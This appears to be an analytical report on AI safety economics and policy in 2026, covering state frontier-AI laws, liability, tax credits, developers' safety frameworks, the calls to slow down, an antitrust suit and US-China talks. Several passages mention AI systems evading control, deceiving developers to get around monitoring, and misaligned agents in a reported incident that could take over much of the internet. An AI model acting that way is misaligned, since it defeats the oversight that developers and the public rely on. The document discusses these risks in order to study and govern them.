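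Safety techniques that take fewer resources clearly help this developer, since it will use the freed resources to make its systems safer or to stay ahead. Persuading it to put more resources into safety might not help if it has already judged the balance correctly, because extra caution could let the reckless competitor win. Shlegeris noted that faster capability research could let the developer put more into safety by giving it more room to slow down, although the effect is weaker if competitors soon learn the same methods.

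Some developers care less about the risks but give in to pressure. If the pressure comes from well-informed employees who threaten to quit, the result can be much the same as with a more concerned developer, because these employees can demand the measures that reduce risk the most at a cost the company will accept. They can also see whether the company keeps its promises.

The result changes when the company tries to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities, such as politicians, the public or poorly informed staff. If they care most about certification, the company in the example spends its entire 8% on it and lowers the risk by one point instead of nine. Cutting the cost of monitoring from 2% to 1% would make no difference, because nobody with influence is asking for monitoring. A larger budget might also be wasted.

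Advocates then need to consider a measure's *political feasibility*, meaning how much of their influence they must use to get the company to adopt it. This depends partly on cost, but also on whether outsiders can understand the measure, which groups happen to like it and whether anyone can verify it. A company may resist a cheap measure that only its own engineers understand, yet accept a more expensive one that journalists and regulators can easily check. Shlegeris thought situations like this could plausibly matter more than those where companies make efficient trade-offs.

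He also favoured techniques that still work when a company applies them without much enthusiasm. This is one reason he was interested in AI control, which is meant to prevent an AI from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Outsiders can test whether safeguards stop a deliberate attempt to get past them, and such tests are more reliable than outsiders' judgements about what an AI is trying to do.

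Shlegeris doubted that governments would limit the total risk a company may impose and let it decide how to comply, though this might restore efficient choices. He expected companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% chance of AI takeover per year, and he thought governments that believed such a figure would do far more than set a limit. If a company officially met a low limit, he would suspect the risk assessment.

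Even a company that mostly ignores the danger may let a few employees work on it. Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagines ten such people with 3% of the company's computation. Commenters thought 1% or even 0.3% was more realistic. Anthropic's newer classifiers add about 1% to the computation used for inference, which would have been about 0.4% of its total spending on computation in 2025, so even a technique that adds this little could use up the entire 0.3%.

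These employees also have to stay out of their colleagues' way, because the company will drop any measure that makes other people's work harder. A technique could therefore require almost no extra computation and fail because it adds a form to fill in or delays a launch by a day. One commenter doubted that any useful safety measure could avoid making other people's work harder. Shlegeris still considered techniques that require little from the company important for these employees, but by 2026 he had become more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices.

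## Laws that make every developer pay

A company that lets its safety staff use only 0.3% of its computation might allow much more if its rivals had to as well. The law can require every developer to adopt the same safety measure. It can also make skipping the measure more expensive through fines and liability, or make adopting it cheaper through subsidies and tax relief.

### When complying is cheaper than paying the fine

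If a safety measure costs *c*, regulators detect a breach with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*, a developer that cares only about money complies when

*c* < *pF*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the act required a safety programme that cost $50 million, a developer would save $49 million by skipping it and paying the maximum first fine, even if regulators caught every breach. The fines would exceed the cost of the programme only after 18 violations, each fined at the maximum.

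A breach can cost more than the fine. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets victims of an accident keep any right to sue they have under other laws, though they can't sue for a breach of the act itself. The company might also lose customers, investors or staff. If the chance of detection is 50%, these other losses must exceed $99 million for the $50 million programme to be cheaper. Anthropic took in more than that every day in the second quarter of 2026, so a modest fine could be effective if the breach also caused a scandal. A modest fine would do much less to enforce a technical measure that customers don't understand.

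The cost of complying also depends on what rivals do. If *b* is the business that a developer loses to rivals that skip the measure, the condition becomes

*c* + *b* < *pF*,

where *F* now includes every loss that follows from detection. Suppose the programme costs $50 million, *b* is $100 million, *F* is $200 million and *p* is 50%. The expected penalty is $100 million. A developer that expects its rivals to skip the programme faces a cost of $150 million and will skip it too. If it expects them to comply, *b* disappears and it will comply. The same law could therefore lead to general compliance or general evasion, and early, visible enforcement might decide which.

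### What present laws require

Three American states regulate the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 and New York's act take effect together in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as sharing one core template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

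New York's version of the template requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, which safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

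Some of the act's provisions directly concern alignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

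But the act sets no minimum for how well aligned a model must be or how much a developer must spend on aligning it. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so the $50 million programme is binding only if the company has promised it. That gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little, although the company can later withdraw a promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

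New York's original bill would have banned deploying any frontier model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation. The amended act has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million.

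Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors check compliance with the law, so they mainly raise *p*. If a detected breach costs a developer $200 million in total and audits raise the chance of detection from 10% to 80%, the most expensive promise worth keeping rises from $20 million to $160 million. Audits do not stop the developer from making promises that are cheaper to keep.

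Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the Californian and New York laws, because all of them generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU rules on general-purpose models are somewhat more demanding. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them. One way to show compliance is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Developers who sign the code agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to proceed if a model exceeds that level, though they set the level largely by themselves.

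The EU's fines are also much larger, at up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. For that company, a $50 million programme is cheaper than a breach if the chance of being caught and fined the maximum is above about 6%.

In 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the act, the duties for high-risk systems in uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The delay gives companies that sell such systems more time, but it has little bearing on what frontier developers must spend on alignment.

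| Law | Main duties for large developers | Outside checks | Does it require costly alignment work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | State enforcement | No, mainly disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours and regular reports on internal use | A dedicated state office | No, unless the developer promises it |
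| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No, but breaking a promise becomes riskier |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The European Commission | Possibly, but developers choose most of the measures |

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of what these frontier rules cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would need €6,000–7,000 for compliance and another €3,000–7,500 for verification, or 5–9% of the system's value. But a frontier model has little in common with such a system. The American laws mostly require staff time for writing, reporting and audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state rules. That could add to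 the work, although the common template should keep the extra cost down.

### Liability and tax relief

Liability law can penalise a dangerous choice that no regulator thought to prohibit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Otherwise, a weak disclosure law could make recklessness cheaper by protecting companies from lawsuits.

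Neither Amodei nor the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks liability is enough by itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability a vital tool but argues that developers' incentives still don't match society's. One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A measure that removes the risk is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1 billion to the developer's shareholders, so they would reject it if it cost $2 billion. Liability also fails if a disaster kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

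Tax relief lowers *c*, the other side of the condition. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers to buy safe products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. They estimate that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They favour taxation partly because politicians reject ordinary regulation as a handicap on American companies alone, whereas a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

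A credit works best for measures that developers are already close to adopting. Suppose a $50 million programme is worth $40 million to a company because it prevents ordinary accidents. A 25% credit reduces the company's cost to $37.5 million, which makes the programme worthwhile without inspectors having to catch violators. If the programme mainly protects outsiders and is worth only $5 million to the company, the credit would have to exceed 90%.

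Governments would also pay for work that companies were already doing. If a developer spends $500 million a year on safety, a 25% credit costs the treasury $125 million before it leads to any new research. Companies would have a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety research, and that label can be hard to dispute. RLHF, for example, made models both better behaved and easier to sell. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) already complained of "safety-washing" in the industry. Still, a credit tied to safety work is better targeted than the general subsidies for computation that Jensen and colleagues modelled.

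### Amodei's plan

On November 30, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law that would do more than require disclosure. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing it enough to get through its most dangerous period safely. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter article *AI*.

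- *Risk assessment.* Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- *Outside testing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check whether a company's safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
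- *A speed limit.* Companies would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
- *Pacing.* The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period comes closest to a compulsory alignment tax, in the form of a delay. It resembles Yudkowsky's careful project, except that the law would require every frontier developer it covers to be equally patient. If the law allowed safety researchers to use the new model during the wait, as Anthropic does under its own rule, it would also give safety work a head start over capability research.

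Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own, with a wait of 14 days instead of 60 to 90. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

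These steps are evidence both for and against the argument that competitors abandon alignment methods that put them at a disadvantage. Anthropic accepted a significant delay without a law requiring it, but that delay is only about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for every developer. Competition may explain the difference, though Amodei also describes the shorter wait as an experiment.

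Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When job candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This gives developers a reason to copy practices that recruits can see and admire. Competition for recruits is less likely to spread a costly change to training that nobody outside the company notices, and Amodei concluded that only law can ensure that every company complies.

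In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated how much time the speed limit would gain. His group's model assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
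| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very wide ranges. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues, although Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. A delay can therefore be expensive for a company and still provide little extra time for alignment. The assumption about small improvements is also generous, since Amodei's wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

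### Small firms and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*) called it foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

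Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance takes 20 people at $500,000 each and a $5 million audit, it costs $15 million a year. That is 3% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.03% for one that earns $50 billion. But a business that adapts a small model for its own use would be far below the state laws' revenue threshold, and a law limited to frontier models wouldn't cover it. Sacks's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a badly drawn threshold than against regulating the largest developers.

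Sacks had made the narrower point in October about a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Sacks expected this definition to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. His concern is reasonable, because if the price of computation halves every two years, crossing a fixed threshold becomes ten times cheaper in less than seven years.

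Anthropic also doubts that a fixed amount of computation will remain a good measure, but for the opposite reason. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company expects dangerous models to need less computation over time. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually switching to tests of capability. A fixed threshold could burden harmless start-ups and also miss a small but dangerous model.

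Exempting small companies is also risky, because one of them could be the twentieth developer whose unchecked system endangers everyone. New York fines only large developers for failing to report an incident, so a start-up with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine if it doesn't.

### Rules that fix the wrong measures

A law that blocks unsafe models works only if the government can recognise them. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he expects its judgements to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is aligned, and a cap slows capability research even if every safety test is wrong. But a cap would also restrict developers whose systems are safe, so it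 gives companies less reason to invest in better alignment techniques.

Companies might also look for lenient evaluators. An evaluator that finds serious faults could then lose customers to one that doesn't, and the pressure to cut safety would move from developers to evaluators. To prevent this, Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

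A federal law could also replace stronger rules with weaker ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's proposal to write the three state laws into federal law and then prevent states from adding to them. This would give companies one set of rules, but if those rules required little more than disclosure, no state could require more expensive safety measures. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

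Congress may not pass anything as demanding as his plan. A bipartisan bill from July proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues for light regulation and points out that any bill must survive the veto of a president who also prefers it.

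### Foreign rivals

In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, partly because of competition from China, and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks told the leading laboratories to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission. A company can slow down on its own, but it cannot make its rivals do the same.

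An American law has the same limitation for Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If a compulsory wait delayed the automation of white-collar work in the United States by 3.5–5 months and Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to 1–2.5 months, and a twelve-month lead to 7–8.5 months. Chinese developers might also slow down if they depend on copying American advances. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead while the law shortens it.

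The United States could therefore probably wait as long as he proposes without losing its lead, but not many times longer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

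## Agreements between developers and between states

An agreement to slow down, or to accept any other competitive disadvantage for the sake of alignment, works only if each party expects the others to keep to it. If a developer expects its rivals to cheat, it has as much reason to drop an alignment technique that puts it at a disadvantage as it did before the agreement. The parties therefore need a way to detect cheating, and a party caught cheating must lose more than it gains.

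### How much trust an agreement needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, modelled two companies that each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. A company receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other company will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

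*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five factors make this more likely.

- *High trust:* each company is confident that the other will cooperate (*p* is high).
- *Shared upside:* both do well if both cooperate (*a* is high).
- *Low exposure:* a company that cooperates alone loses little (*b* is not much worse than *d*).
- *Low advantage:* a company that defects alone gains little (*c* is low).
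- *Shared downside:* both do badly if both defect (*d* is low).

A made-up example shows how the alignment tax affects the trust an agreement needs. If two developers both use a technique, each earns $10 billion minus the technique's cost. If only one uses it, that developer earns $5 billion minus the cost, because customers leave. The other earns $10 billion, but loses $4 billion if the first finds out and ends their cooperation. If both skip it, accidents reduce their profits to $6 billion each. The table shows how likely the other developer must be to comply before a developer should comply too.

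| Cost of the technique | Nobody can detect cheating | Half of cheating comes to light | All cheating comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | Never worth complying | 40% | 24% |
| $1 billion | Never worth complying | 67% | 40% |
| $3 billion | Never worth complying | Never worth complying | 80% |

Cutting the cost from $1 billion to $0.2 billion helps as much here as doubling the chance of detection from 50% to 100%. This supports Christiano's view that a smaller alignment tax makes coordination easier. But if nobody can detect cheating, an agreement to use even the cheapest technique in the table fails, because cheating still saves $0.2 billion.

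Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can build trust and retaliate against cheating. Askell and colleagues warned that trust can also unravel, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less in return. Vague agreements add to the problem, because if "responsible development" has no clear meaning, a company can cut its safety work and no one can say that it broke its word.

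The American nuclear power and chemical industries have both tried to regulate themselves. Nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice, while chemical companies ran a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues reported that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

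### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. If OpenAI kept that promise, it would lose less influence by falling behind, so it would have less reason to cut safety in order to win.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm, to allow it to lower its standards. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

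Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the last condition limits how far standards could fall. If two developers adopted the same clause, neither could cut its safeguards below the other's, so they could not keep lowering them in response to each other. A third developer without such a clause could still lead both to reduce their safeguards to just above its own level. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

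In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more broadly that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Its policy already allowed lower safeguards if a rival passed the same level without equivalent ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, arguing that some promises make sense only if other companies match them.

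Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. PC Gamer quotes the policy's reasoning that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix was still in the policy in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

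These clauses are good evidence that leading developers accept much of the argument for the competitiveness requirement. Before facing the choice, the developers expected that they might not make large sacrifices for safety unless their competitors did too. The conditions also make the prediction more specific, since Anthropic's willingness to delay depends on having a lead, as a developer's does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

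The companies' actions in 2026 fit the prediction less well. OpenAI twice paused training and Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, both without waiting for rivals to agree. A company with a clause that permits it to lower its safeguards will not necessarily do so.

Weakening a published promise also damages trust. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to developers' safety promises. In Askell and colleagues' model, this loss of trust lowers *p* for every later agreement.

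### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said a pause would be workable only if the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one.

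On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed their aim in a company statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

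The timing was partly due to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman saying that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to new capabilities.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for a slowdown to begin, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because he feared that within 6–12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

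His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also agreed that AI development needed to slow down.

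Musk's agreement is only weak evidence against Giansiracusa's prediction, because an executive can support a collective slowdown and still compete at full speed until it starts. The promise to admit evaluators is more useful because outsiders can check whether a company has kept it.

### Competition law

The companies soon faced a legal problem under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that jointly slow the improvement of their products could break the law even if their motive is safety.

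On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow legal waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, but they do not claim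 that the safety concerns are false.

A complaint is only an allegation, and talks about safety do not prove an agreement on speed. The case still shows how competition law can discourage the openness that builds trust. A company that publicly offers to slow down if others do may both reassure its rivals and help a plaintiff.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court held that competitors could not defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument, although they might argue that a temporary limit on untested systems differs from a ban on price competition.

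In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts who discussed the problem opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One recommended prompt use of existing procedures that let companies describe a plan and get the Justice Department's or Federal Trade Commission's view of it. The same expert warned that industries had often used safety as cover for standards that restricted competition. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that regulators should, or legally could, weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

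Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse but also proposed a way to structure safety talks between companies.

Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can usually publish safety research, develop technical standards together and jointly lobby for a law. If Congress limited the pace of AI development, each company would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement. If a technique adds so little overhead that companies adopt it individually, they need no agreement, which is a practical advantage of reducing the alignment tax.

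### The White House Accord

On September 29, eleven days after the consumers sued, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the agreement did not address speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

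1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

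The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

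The accord names no penalties and, unlike the nuclear industry's scheme, has no regulator behind it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Private findings may help a company's board find faults, but they give rivals little reason to trust that company.

The accord could still reduce the competitive disadvantage of some safety work. If all five developers pay for similar audits, none of them loses ground to the others. The accord helps much less with a technique that delays a model, because any signatory can still gain by moving faster. Gan therefore expects the accord not to slow the race.

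### The United States and China

Chinese developers did not sign the accord, so American companies would still have foreign rivals even if every signatory complied fully. ABC News reports that Amodei described three possible agreements between governments, from the most to the least feasible. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. They could require developers to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. Or they could limit how fast AI systems improve their successors.

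Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter an attack. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. That holds only if both sides slow down by similar amounts.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not require any developer to spend more on alignment.

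Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

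Oral promises and general principles can prepare the way for a treaty, but they let each side decide what it has promised. The Montreal Protocol instead specified how much countries had to cut ozone-depleting substances and by when. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on computation, training or the speed of progress.

### What inspectors could check

Computation is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the power. Determining what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can serve customers, improve capabilities or test safety. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model, so from outside it can look like ordinary use.

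People inside a company can learn much more than outsiders can. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place in banks. With the same kind of access as employees, they could examine training records, check whether the company had run the promised tests, and report incidents. Governments would find it much harder to accept foreign evaluators, who might learn military or commercial secrets.

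Even full access to a model would not show whether it is aligned, since no test can yet establish that. Ideas are also hard to monitor, because a researcher can discover a more efficient training method without using many chips. A developer can also copy a finished model to another site in secret. Scientists could detect illegal CFCs in the air, but no instrument can detect such a breach from a distance.

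The accuracy that inspectors need depends on how strict the agreement is. In Gan's model, a laboratory that devotes a constant share *x* of its computation to capability research gets through the takeoff period in

*T* = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83√(0.5/*x*)) months.

Suppose a laboratory secretly adds 1% of its total computation to its permitted share.

| Permitted share for capability research | Takeoff period if the laboratory complies | Time gained by cheating |
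|---|---|---|
| 50% (the racing speed) | 18 months | About 3 days |
| 7.7% | 30 months | Just under a month |
| 0.06% | 69 months | About two years |

Under the strictest limit, the hidden 1% is many times the permitted amount, so inspectors would have to notice very small diversions. The middle limit is much easier to enforce because a similar diversion gains little, but it leaves a much higher risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario.
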